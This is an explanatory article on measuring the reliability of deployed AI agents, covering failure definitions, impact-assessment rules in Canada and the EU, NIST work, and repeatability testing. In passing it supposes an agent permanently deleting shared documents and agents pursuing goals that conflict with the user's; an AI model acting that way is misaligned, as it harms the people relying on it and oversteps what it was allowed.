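# How to measure the reliability of deployed AI systems in real workflows

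## What reliability means for an AI system in use

The reliability of an AI system is the probability that it performs its intended function, under stated conditions, over a stated period or number of uses. Reliability matters once an organisation uses a system to answer customers, process refunds or repair software. A few trials may have shown that the system can do the job, but not how often it will do so next month, when other people word the requests and a supplier has changed part of the system.

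Many of these systems are agents, which carry out a task in several steps using tools such as a search engine, a database or a payment service. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) drew on 20 interviews with development teams and 86 survey responses about agents in production or pilot use. It found that the developers' main difficulty was reliability, which it describes as "consistent correct behavior over time".

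### The engineering definition

Engineers defined reliability long before anyone applied the term to AI. Electropedia (2015), the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines it as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given interval and under given conditions. A second Electropedia entry quantifies this ability as the probability of performing as required over the interval. The interval can be measured in time, operating cycles or distance run, provided that whoever makes the claim states the unit. The conditions include how people operate and maintain the item, how heavily they load it, and its surroundings. *Reliability (glossary)* in SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers, adds that someone must explicitly define the function.

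This is routine for a water pump, which must deliver so many litres a minute, within a certain temperature range, for so many hours. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applied the same wording to AI in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of a risk framework it is now revising. NIST distinguishes reliability from accuracy, which is how close results are to the true values, and from robustness, which is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances.

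The AI field uses the term "reliability" more loosely. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) notes that the term has no standardised definition across industries, and attributes most of the disagreement to differing views of what counts as performance. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are still drafting *Reliability assessment of AI systems*, which reached the working-draft stage in May 2026. An earlier ISO/IEC committee paper, *Outline for Reliability of AI systems* (2024), leaves the scope of reliability unsettled. Its introduction places factual correctness outside a reliability assessment, but one of its sample cases is a scheduling agent that fails on reliability because it proposes overlapping or otherwise incorrect meetings. The sample case seems the better guide, because a scheduling agent that runs all day without crashing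 but books the wrong meetings is not performing its function.

### What a reliability claim has to state

If a retailer announces that its refund assistant is 98% reliable, the figure means very little by itself. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), a reliability claim is valid only with a definition of failure, a specification of the operating conditions and documented evidence.

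How evaluators define failure determines what they count. A run is one attempt by the system at one task, such as handling a single refund request. The assistant may tell the customer that the money is on its way when the payment system has no record of the refund. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the example of a flight booking, where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, whatever the agent says in its last message. Even when the outcome is correct, the trajectory, which is the ordered record of what the agent did during the run, may reveal a fault, such as refunding the right sum without checking who the customer was. Pan, Hong and Xie count unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and policy violations as failures even when the result is right. They count it as a success when the system recognises that it lacks grounds for an answer and passes the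 case to a person.

They also count a correct answer as a failure if the system's written reasoning is invalid. That rule is difficult to apply because, as they acknowledge, a model may reach a conclusion some other way and then write a fluent chain of reasoning to account for it. Anthropic offers a more practical standard for the definition as a whole, that two experts in the field, judging separately, should reach the same verdict on a run. In Anthropic's own testing, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, but the run failed under the written grading criteria.

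Operating conditions are the users, inputs, tools and settings that the claim covers. If the retailer tested the assistant on typed requests in English, the 98% does not apply to phone calls in Spanish. Whoever makes the claim must also specify whether it covers hostile use. Pan, Hong and Xie include adversarial conditions in the specification. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) considers only natural variation and accidental faults. Either choice is workable, but a buyer who wrongly assumes that hostile use is included will overestimate what the tests covered.

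Evidence of reliability comes from testing before release and from monitoring and incident analysis afterwards. Calculating a failure rate also requires the exposure, which is the amount of use over which failures are counted. Twelve wrong refunds in a week are alarming if there were 300 requests but may be tolerable if there were 30,000. Without the exposure, engineers can learn about causes from incident reports but can't calculate a failure rate. The unit of exposure also matters. Pan, Hong and Xie mention miles, task-hours and tool calls. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, use task duration where classical reliability uses clock time, because a longer task gives an agent more steps at which to go wrong. A failure rate "per task" is hard to interpret when some tasks would take a person five minutes and others two hours.

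Evidence also goes out of date. It applies to the exact configuration the organisation tested, so a new prompt, tool or model means retesting whatever the change affects. Drift, a gradual change in the inputs, the right answers or the system's behaviour, can undermine a claim even if nobody has changed the software.

Rabanser and colleagues doubt that the classical definition transfers directly to AI agents. An agent can reach a good result by an unsafe route, so "failure" is ambiguous. It may meet web pages and instructions that no designer listed, so there is no fixed mix of demands over which to calculate a failure rate. Its environment also keeps changing. They therefore present their own measures as a working substitute while the field develops formal methods. Their objection is strong for a general-purpose agent that browses the web for any task, but weaker for the refund assistant,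 whose owner can check last quarter's requests to see what people ask for. For narrow jobs like this one, limited reliability claims are already possible.

### Why the deployed system is the thing to measure

A deployed system is the model together with its prompts, tools, retrieved data, software and the people who check its work. Pan, Hong and Xie use a maintenance assistant to illustrate why evaluating the model alone is not enough. In their example, the system fails even though no individual component appears to have failed. The assistant retrieves a procedure that has been replaced by a newer one, the language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it and carries out the wrong action.

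An AI assistant can easily retrieve the wrong version of a document. Many assistants use similarity search, which converts the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers, then returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Two versions of a procedure share most of their wording, so the version number hardly affects the result, as Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025) explain in *VersionRAG*. In their example, someone asks about a setting in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a programming library. The search ranks the pages for versions 2.1 to 2.5 highest, which describe a setting that version 2.0 does not have.

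Checks on the source do not help here. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a study of the memory stores that agents read from, deals with an organisation's own revoked policy. The policy passes every check of where it came from, because the organisation did write it. Checking that the policy is still in force when an agent reads it would catch the error. In the maintenance case, an engineer could test the search for relevance, the model for faithfulness to its source and the technician for following instructions, see all three pass, and still miss the failure.

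Catching it requires following the workflow, which is the whole sequence of steps that machines and people take to turn a request into finished work. For the technician's employer, the finished work is a correctly serviced machine, and the model's summary is one step toward it.

The same reasoning applies when a supplier changes the model. ISO/IEC describe a product that always calls the newest version of a commercial language model. Updates have improved performance overall, but some have changed the output format so that the surrounding software can no longer use the output. The outline treats this as a quality or adaptability issue for the model and a reliability failure for the product. The supplier's test scores cannot show whether an update will cause such a failure, because the supplier did not test the buyer's software.

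### Reliability, capability and risk

Most benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, measure capability: what a system can do at its best or on average. Two equally capable systems can still be very different to work with.

Say the retailer tries out two refund assistants, and each handles 90% of requests correctly. The first fails on every order paid for with a gift card, which is a tenth of the total, and on no others. The second fails at random, so it may get a request right once and wrong the next time. A benchmark that reports average success gives them the same score. But the manager can send gift-card orders to a clerk and let the first assistant handle the rest. The manager can't tell which requests the second will get wrong, so either a clerk checks every refund or the retailer accepts that one in ten will be wrong.

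Both assistants have the same chance of success on a request picked at random from the whole stream, so the engineering definition rates them equally for a single use. Their ratings differ if the manager restates the operating conditions to exclude gift cards, because this removes all of the first assistant's failures, while no exclusion helps the second. The assistants also differ on repeated runs of the same task, which is why some researchers report pass^k, the probability that all k runs of a task succeed. Rabanser and colleagues use the same contrast to argue that accuracy omits information a deployer needs, since failures on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks permit targeted repairs and guardrails.

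That argument depends on the failing requests being identifiable. If they had no visible feature in common, the manager would have to find them by testing before routing around them. Random failure also has one advantage when answers are easy to check, as with program code that either passes its tests or doesn't, because a user can rerun the second kind of system until it succeeds. Rerunning the first assistant doesn't help, since it fails on gift-card requests every time.

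Risk takes into account the consequences of failure. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents with the same task accuracy. One occasionally misnames a folder, and the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. Although they fail equally often, an office would not treat them as interchangeable. Impact assessments, in which an organisation sets out whom a system could harm and how, mainly address risk. Whether failures are acceptable also depends on human review. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be useful to someone who reads everything it produces, but unacceptable if its output takes effect unread.

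### The dimensions of reliability

A single probability gives engineers little guidance on what to fix. Rabanser and colleagues surveyed practice in aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and other safety-critical industries, and found four concerns that recur under different names. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan compare these concerns to what people value in a reliable coworker.

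Consistency means that a system behaves the same way each time it repeats a task under identical conditions. US aviation regulators require flight-critical software to execute deterministically. An agent built on a language model generally does not, and might approve a refund on three attempts and deny it on two, for the same customer under the same policy. The steps it takes and its costs can also vary, even when the outcome doesn't. Robustness is how well a system maintains its performance when wording, formats or tools change in ways that should not matter. For example, "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" should lead to the same result, and that result should not change if an update alters how a database writes dates.

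Predictability is the system's ability to identify when it is likely to fail. Part of this is calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches its actual success rate. Rabanser and colleagues cite Air Canada's chatbot, which told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline refused the claim, and a tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to pay damages. The chatbot's answer gave no sign of doubt, and the system had no way to defer to the authoritative policy.

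The fourth dimension is bounded severity, a limit on how bad a failure can get. Aviation authorities aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The researchers call this dimension "safety" in a deliberately narrow sense and leave it out of their overall score, because an average would understate the risk of a system that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

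Pan, Hong and Xie adopt these four and add two for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory. Recoverability is how well people can detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure. A mistaken refund is a smaller problem if the retailer can cancel it within the hour than if the money is gone for good. Governability is whether people can audit and constrain the system's decisions over time, which includes tracing where a stored record came from and deleting it when they are obliged to.

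This list is broader than the engineering definition of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that only consistency and robustness correspond to classical reliability. Older engineering literature treats safety and reliability as separate parts of dependability. So a high score on all six dimensions is not a probability of working correctly, and bounded severity overlaps with risk.

Reliability can also be divided in other ways. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) uses consistency, robustness and fault tolerance. Fault tolerance here means recovery from breakdowns such as timeouts, which Rabanser and colleagues count as part of robustness. The software quality model in *ISO 25010* lists faultlessness, availability, fault tolerance and recoverability. Availability means that the system is up and accessible when someone needs it. Rabanser and colleagues exclude it as a property of the servers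 rather than of the agent's behaviour. A customer whose chat window doesn't respond would probably not accept that distinction, so a retailer measuring its whole service has reason to include availability. It may also have reason to drop a dimension for some uses, such as consistency for a brainstorming tool, which is less useful if it produces the same ideas every time.

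## Why impact assessments rarely measure reliability

Some governments require an impact assessment before an AI system goes into service, and some companies write one voluntarily. These assessments describe possible harms and planned safeguards, but an organisation can complete any of the main versions in good faith without finding out how often its system makes mistakes.

### What the assessments require

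Canada's federal government has required impact assessments for new automated decision systems since 2020. The *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires the assistant deputy minister in charge of a programme, or another named official, to complete the assessment and publish the results before the system enters production. Officials fill it in at the start of the design phase and again before launch. They review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

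Officials first score a project with the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* before there is a system to test. The tool has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk answers earn up to 169 points, and the percentage earned places the project at one of four impact levels, which determine the safeguards it needs. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points may deduct 15% from its risk score. For example, a project with 90 risk points has 53% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III, "high impact". If the department also earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, the risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the project drops to Level II.

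Officials describe the performance they expect against their targets and how well the system performs for clients of different backgrounds, but the guidance does not require a measured failure rate for either. It also tells officials who don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit, but it makes the project look safer when officials can't answer a risk question.

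ISO/IEC 42005, a 2025 international standard, covers impact assessments by any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. The organisation decides who carries out the assessment and when to repeat it over the system's life. The assessment should document foreseeable failures and misuse, among other things. But the standard is guidance, so organisations aren't required by it to measure how often those failures happen.

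Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment for certain high-risk systems, a category that includes AI for hiring, education and credit. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must do the assessment if it is a public body, provides public services, or uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It must complete the assessment before first use and update it when the facts change. The assessment covers the people the system is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm, the arrangements for human oversight, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. The deployer must also describe how long and how often it intends to use the system, but Article 27 does not require it to count the system's failures.

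The EU's AI Office will supply a questionnaire template for these assessments. An earlier proposal, *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), shows what a questionnaire can miss. It includes a good question about whether the team will consider the context and the effects on vulnerable groups when deciding which types of error matter most. The best available answer is that the team has plans in place to do this. A team could truthfully give that answer whether its system went wrong once in a thousand cases or once in ten.

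The large AI developers assess their own models, mostly before release, under what are usually called safety frameworks. These rely on capability thresholds. A threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, at which the developer should add safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework both work this way. Testers try to draw out the model's best performance, because a dangerous ability matters even if it appears only some of the time. They are in effect interested in pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. A retailer that wants its refunds handled correctly needs to know pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed, and neither framework requires the developer to report it for ordinary work.

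### Where the rules do mention reliability

Regulators already address reliability. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which links types of AI risk to existing frameworks, traces reliability to the EU AI Act, an ISO/IEC management standard, NIST's framework and the OECD's principles, among others. But an organisation can comply with these texts without choosing a quantity to measure, a sample to measure it on or a margin of error.

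NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, lists "valid and reliable" first among seven characteristics of a trustworthy system and treats it as the foundation for the rest. Organisations that build or use AI can apply the framework voluntarily at any stage. It recommends that they demonstrate a system's validity and reliability and monitor its behaviour in production. But NIST allows them to measure performance "qualitatively or quantitatively" and lets them decide how much risk to tolerate. A retailer could therefore follow the recommendations by describing its testing in writing, without giving a failure rate.

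The EU AI Act goes further by requiring a number. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the instructions for a high-risk system must declare its levels of accuracy and the metrics used to measure them. The provider, which is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, is responsible for this. The system must also perform consistently throughout its lifecycle, which is close to the engineering idea of reliability as working correctly over a stated period.

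A buyer may still learn very little from the declared accuracy. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without specifying one, and the provider can choose the metric, the number of test cases and whether to run each case more than once. A declared accuracy of 95% could come from 38 correct answers out of 40 or from 3,800 out of 4,000, and chance can affect the smaller test's result much more. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, argue that assessors need to justify their choice of metrics, since an audit is effective only if it includes the right ones. For example, if nine in ten applicants for a benefit are eligible, a system that approves everybody is 90% accurate but never identifies an ineligible applicant.

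Better methods may follow, because Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, though it sets no deadline. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) examines the difficulties of putting the robustness and cybersecurity rules into practice, partly to inform that work. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the first substantive amendment to the Act, obliges the Commission to request the supporting technical standards "without undue delay", and these could specify a test method, which the Act does not.

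After a system is sold, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on its performance over its lifetime, following a written monitoring plan. The article does not prescribe a failure rate, a sample size or how often to check. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan by February 2026. The amended Act instead provides for guidance that includes a template, due by 2 September 2027. Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, but a count of incidents alone does not give a failure rate.

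Most of these duties are not yet in force, because the 2026 amendment postponed them. Articles 15 and 27 will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for employment, education and credit, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. They will apply to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The rules that define a high-risk system start on the same dates, so Article 72 will have little practical effect before then. A system already on the market by its date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

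Canada also has monitoring duties outside its questionnaire. The 2023 version of the Directive requires departments to monitor outcomes on a schedule and publish information on the system's effectiveness. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments test for accuracy before launch and record complaints, unexpected impacts and each time staff override the system. Departments already have to document the system's decisions, so they could divide overrides by decisions to get a rough failure rate, although it would miss errors that staff didn't notice. The government amended the Directive in June 2025 and, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, enhanced its provisions on testing and monitoring.

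### What practitioners told NIST

Legal texts can't show whether organisations measure reliability voluntarily. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation looked into this in 2025 by holding three online workshops on monitoring AI systems in use and reviewing 87 papers. Rao, Keller and colleagues published the results in March 2026 as *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4).

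Two of the workshops were small and by invitation, one with 33 specialists from federal agencies and the other with 26 people from universities, civil society and industry. The third, for NIST's AI Consortium, had 157 participants. That makes 216, although the document gives the total as over 250. Staff took notes but made no recordings, and two reviewers sorted the statements by theme. The literature review began with 23 papers and grew through citations and participants' suggestions. A paper qualified if it contained a real case of monitoring or advanced the methods for it, and the cut-off was June 2025.

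Rao and colleagues derived six categories of monitoring from this material. Functionality monitoring is the closest to reliability, since it checks whether the system still works as intended. Operational monitoring checks that the infrastructure provides consistent service. Human factors monitoring examines how people and the system interact. Security monitoring looks for vulnerabilities to attack and misuse, compliance monitoring looks for breaches of laws and policies, and large-scale impacts monitoring looks for broad effects on society.

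The problems with functionality monitoring were basic. Participants asked whether anyone had established a baseline of normal performance to compare later results with. They wanted thresholds at which a decline would trigger a review. They lacked good sets of verified answers to check a system's output against, and they had trouble detecting drift. Tracking performance over a long period took extra logging and staff time.

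Other gaps affected every category. Participants had no trusted standards for monitoring methods, and information moved poorly between the companies that build models and the organisations that use them. It was often unclear who should monitor systems and how often, and one participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Another called recording uncertainty in monitoring results "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". If this neglect is typical, even organisations that have measured a failure rate may not know how far to trust it.

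Human factors produced the widest range of difficulties, including weak evidence on how people's behaviour changes as they use a system. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject, because it took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published papers. This is a serious gap for a refund assistant whose answers a clerk approves, because the clerk is part of the deployed system.

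The document describes well what practitioners find hard, but it can't show how common each problem is. At the largest workshop, about 84 of the 157 participants identified as academic researchers and only about 42 as deployers or distributors, who are the most likely to hold records of live failures. Participants could choose more than one role.

### Explanations for the missing failure rate

Timing only partly explains why impact assessments rarely measure reliability. In both Canada and the EU, the main assessment comes before launch, when there is no live use in which to measure failures. Rao and colleagues add that tests at that stage mostly take place in controlled settings, which leave out much of the variety of real use. But a team can still run a system hundreds of times on old cases before launch and count how often it fails. After launch, Canadian departments must review their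 assessments and EU deployers must update theirs when circumstances change. Those reviews and updates would be a natural place to report a measured failure rate, yet neither instrument requires one.

The purpose of the assessments explains more. Their designers wanted officials to think about harm to people, as the official texts show. Article 27 is organised around affected groups and the risks to them. Canada's form awards up to 52 points for impacts on areas such as rights, health and income, the largest share after data. On this reading, the assessments lack a failure rate because governments set out to learn something else. That does not explain why the monitoring rules, which are about performance, also do not specify which quantity to measure.

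One reason impact assessments rarely measure reliability is that developers and deployers hold different data. The company that supplies the retailer's refund assistant knows how the system performed on its own test cases, while the retailer knows which refunds customers later disputed. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that developers don't know how customers use their models unless a deployer monitors that use and reports it back. Even willing partners may be unable to share records, because activity logs can contain personal data and suppliers may have made privacy commitments to their business customers.

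The AI Act keeps this division. The provider declares the accuracy and runs the post-market monitoring, while the deployer writes the rights assessment. The deployer must take the provider's instructions into account and, where relevant, report problems to the provider. The amended Act also requires providers of high-risk systems and most of their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the supplier will give. That may help with components such as a language model, but the retailer still holds the records of disputed refunds.

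Measuring reliability can also be expensive, because to count failures an organisation needs ground truth, meaning a verified right answer for each case it checks. One paper in NIST's review describes such answers in live systems as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". A clerk can check a refund against the payment record in a few minutes, but a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. The difficulty of getting these answers is a good explanation for why organisations avoid measuring reliability, but a weaker one for why impact assessment forms don't require it, since a department can check just a sample of its cases.

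Participants also told NIST that organisations have little incentive to report incidents, that much of the relevant information is proprietary, and that customers may not want to pay for monitoring. A company that publishes a 3% error rate may look worse than a competitor that publishes nothing. The evidence is mostly testimony, though, and no one has measured how many failures go unreported for this reason. Weak incentives may explain why organisations don't report failures voluntarily. They are a less convincing reason for mandatory forms to omit failure rates, because a government that can make departments publish an impact score could make them publish a failure rate too.

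### The defence of impact assessments

A reasonable defence of the current forms is that they are meant to identify harm, which a system can cause even when it does exactly what its owner intended every time. For example, an employer might specify a hiring filter that rejects anyone with a two-year gap in their career. The filter could score perfectly on a reliability test, while an impact assessment might show that it excludes people who left work to care for a child. Rabanser and colleagues make a related point about agents, which can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that conflict with what the user wants. They also worry that companies will use good reliability scores to justify releasing a system too early.

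Impact assessments and reliability tests also use different methods. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* treats performing correctly and failing safely as matters for separate audits. Someone who is good at consulting affected communities may not know how to design a test with repeated runs, and there is no strong reason to report both kinds of work in one document.

The defence is weaker if it means that assessors don't need the failure rate. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Take a benefits office that decides 20,000 claims a year. If its system wrongly refuses one claim in a hundred, 200 households lose money they are entitled to. If it wrongly refuses one in twenty, 1,000 do. The affected groups and the type of harm are the same in both cases, so two assessments that describe only those could be identical. The office needs someone to measure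 the rate, even if they use a different form.

Assessors may not have good data on harm either. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) criticises governance for evaluating models instead of their impacts, and argues that data on impacts does not yet exist. The claim about data is probably too sweeping, since some departments and companies keep records of complaints. But it suggests that people who care about harm and people who care about reliability both lack evidence from real use.

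### A draft framework for testing in context

NIST has since proposed a way for organisations to design such tests themselves. On 7 August 2026 it announced a draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2, 2026), and invited comments until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The framework has four stages, starting with what an organisation wants to find out and ending with an assessment built for that purpose. NIST intends it for everything from simple statistical models to agents.

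The finished assessment, called a TEVV-Athlon, puts the system through a set of "Events" and "Tools". These produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. The refund retailer might choose correct payment as one concept. It could then have the assistant handle last quarter's requests as an event, and use a tool that compares the results with the payment database. To measure consistency as well, it could have the assistant handle each request several times.

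NIST's new AI evaluation framework lets each organisation set its own objectives. This flexibility addresses a complaint from the workshops that monitoring depends so heavily on how a system is used that general-purpose metrics and tools are hard to build. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, welcomes the framework as a useful change of perspective for leaders who rely on checklists. However, an organisation could follow the method carefully and never repeat a run or calculate a failure rate. Two suppliers could also test similar products in ways that a buyer can't compare.

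The vocabulary is also still unsettled. NIST requested comments on the definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation, among other subjects. In a parallel project, it is preparing a general framework for these activities to give to standards bodies. So far, NIST has listed the framework as a draft outline.

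## Running the same task many times

The most direct way to find out whether a system works consistently is to give it the same task several times and compare the results. Repeatability is how closely the results agree when the input and conditions stay the same. Most ordinary software does well on this test. A spreadsheet, for example, adds up a column the same way every time. A system built on a language model often gives different results.

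### Why identical inputs give different outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every token it could write next. The software converts these scores into probabilities and uses them to pick a token at random. If the refund assistant reaches a point where "approve" has a probability of 60% and "deny" has 40%, about six out of ten customers with the same request would get a refund.

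A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of token. The software divides every score by the temperature T, so a token's probability is proportional to exp(score / T). At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay as the model produced them. At 0.5, the gaps widen, so probabilities of 60% and 40% become about 69% and 31%. At 0, the software takes the token with the highest score. Google lets developers set the temperature of Gemini 3 Flash from 0 to 2, with a default of 1 (Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek, 2026, *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*).

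A model's output can vary between runs even at a temperature of zero, which should make it identical every time. In 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced this variation to arithmetic. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order of a calculation can change its result. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The company's researchers added the same eight numbers in thousands of random orders and got 102 different totals.

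Rounding alone does not explain the variation, because a computer that adds the same numbers in the same order always gets the same total. Thinking Machines rejects the common theory that the variation in language models comes from parallel hardware finishing calculations in an unpredictable order. It repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result each time.

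Its own explanation is batching. A server processes several customers' requests together, in batches whose size varies with traffic. When the batch is large, each processor core can do a whole sum for one request, but when it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then combines the parts, which changes the order of the additions. The reply to a refund request can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service, even though none of their text is included in it.

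The resulting differences are tiny, but when two tokens have almost the same score, rounding can determine which one the model picks. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so one changed word can change the rest of the run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) twice asked the same model, at temperature zero, to add a feature to the code that divides lists into pages in Django, a framework for building websites. The two runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, inserted its code in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched a whole directory and succeeded.

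An agent's results also vary because its environment changes. For example, a web page may have new content, or a database may respond too slowly. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a desktop computer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 61.2% of tasks in all three runs when the desktop was unchanged, but 55.7% when two of the three runs used desktops with cosmetic changes.

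Vague instructions leave more room for this variation, since an agent can follow one reasonable interpretation on one run and another on the next. When the same researchers rewrote the tasks to spell out what counted as success, the share that GPT-5 completed three times out of three rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. They took the extra detail from the grading scripts, which an ordinary user doesn't have, so the gain in normal use may be smaller. Still, rewording an instruction takes little effort, and the owner of a system can do it without access to the model.

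### Temperature zero and batch-invariant computation

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how setting the temperature to zero affects agents that repair software. With a model called DeepSWE-preview, two runs typically diverged at the 5th token at the recommended temperature and at the 56th token at zero. The scores of whole test rounds varied just as much at zero, and the average success rate fell by about a third, from 31.4% to 20.4%. Another model, Devstral-2, scored about the same at both settings.

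Batch-invariant computation removes the arithmetic cause by adding the numbers for each request in the same order, whatever the size of the batch. Engineers have to rewrite the three operations in a language model that involve long sums: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. The software runs more slowly as a result, because it can no longer switch to whichever method uses the hardware best. Thinking Machines describes one batch-invariant method for normalisation as having "decent (but not peak) performance". Results may still differ between types of processor and versions of the software. Only the operator of the server can make the change, so a retailer that rents a model depends on its supplier to do it.

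Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues combined temperature zero with batch-invariant computation on three smaller models. The share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. None became fully repeatable. For example, the model that reached 18.0% succeeded in 25.9% of individual runs, and the two figures would have been equal if each task had had the same outcome every time. The remaining variation presumably came from the desktop.

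An assistant that always gives the same output for the same input can still be unreliable. It would misread the same request the same way every time, and adding a comma to the request could change the result. The clearest benefit of repeatability is that engineers can reproduce a failure exactly and check whether they have fixed it.

### How to run a repeatability test

The tester should hold fixed everything that defines the system: the model version, the prompt, the tools, the reference documents, the temperature, and any time or step limits. These limits can differ widely. Bjarnason and colleagues allowed up to 500 tool calls per run in one agent program and 100 in another. Rabanser and colleagues stopped customer-service tasks after five minutes and research questions after ten.

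These settings should match the live service. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, to exclude variation from random sampling. They acknowledge that this may overstate the reliability of agents that perform best at a higher temperature. Their choice makes sense for a researcher looking for causes, but a retailer that wants to know what its customers experience should test at the temperature its live service uses.

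The model version can be hard to hold fixed. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, used two OpenAI models that were available only under undated names, so OpenAI could have changed them between experiments. To test a new instruction, Liu reran the old one alongside it instead of relying on the earlier results, so that any change in the model would affect both sets of runs.

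Between runs, the tester resets whatever the system may have altered, including databases, files, conversation history and stored memories. If the assistant refunds an order in the first run and nobody restores the database, the second run starts with an order already refunded, which is a different task. The tester should also switch off any cache that returns saved answers, or a single answer may count several times. Spreading the runs out also helps, because runs made seconds apart may share server conditions. Dalla Pria and colleagues waited 60 seconds between runs of a question. A retailer could run the task during both busy and quiet hours.

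The tester should record the outcome of each run, the final state of any database, the full trajectory, the cost, the time taken, any errors, the date and the settings. The tester should also record crashed runs as failures, because dropping them would make a system that crashes half the time but is otherwise correct appear perfect.

### Measuring agreement between runs

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of pairs of runs with the same result. Suppose the assistant approves a refund in three of five runs and denies it in two. Of the ten possible pairs, three agree on approval and one on denial, so exact agreement is 40%. Some researchers instead report the share of runs that match the most common answer, which here is 60%. Because the two measures can give different figures for the same runs, a report should specify which one it uses.

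Exact agreement is too strict for free text, where two answers can have the same meaning in different words. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, use a more general formula, which gives each pair a similarity between 0 and 1 and averages over all pairs:

agreement = (sum of the similarities of all pairs) / (n(n − 1) / 2), for n runs.

Dalla Pria and colleagues asked each model the same 15 questions about bird flu 30 times. They used software that converts a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and compared the lists for all 435 pairs of answers to each question. The average similarity was 0.932 for GPT-5 and 0.968 for Gemini 3 Flash. They rescaled the scores so that two unrelated texts would score about 0.5 instead of 0, so these averages are less impressive than they look, but they still suggest that most of the variation was in the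 wording.

Similarity scores can be misleading when a small difference in the text matters a great deal. "You are eligible for a refund" and "You are not eligible for a refund" differ by only one word, so they may get a high score. For the refund assistant, comparing the decision and the amount is safer.

The trajectories can differ even when the outcomes agree. Rabanser and colleagues compare them in two ways. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares how often each type of action occurs, regardless of sequence. Levenshtein distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other, and this count is divided by the length of the longer sequence. Suppose one run looks up the order, checks the policy, verifies the customer and pays, while another verifies the customer before checking the policy. Both runs contain the same actions, so the divergence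 is 0. Turning one four-action sequence into the other takes two edits, so the Levenshtein distance is 2/4, or 0.5.

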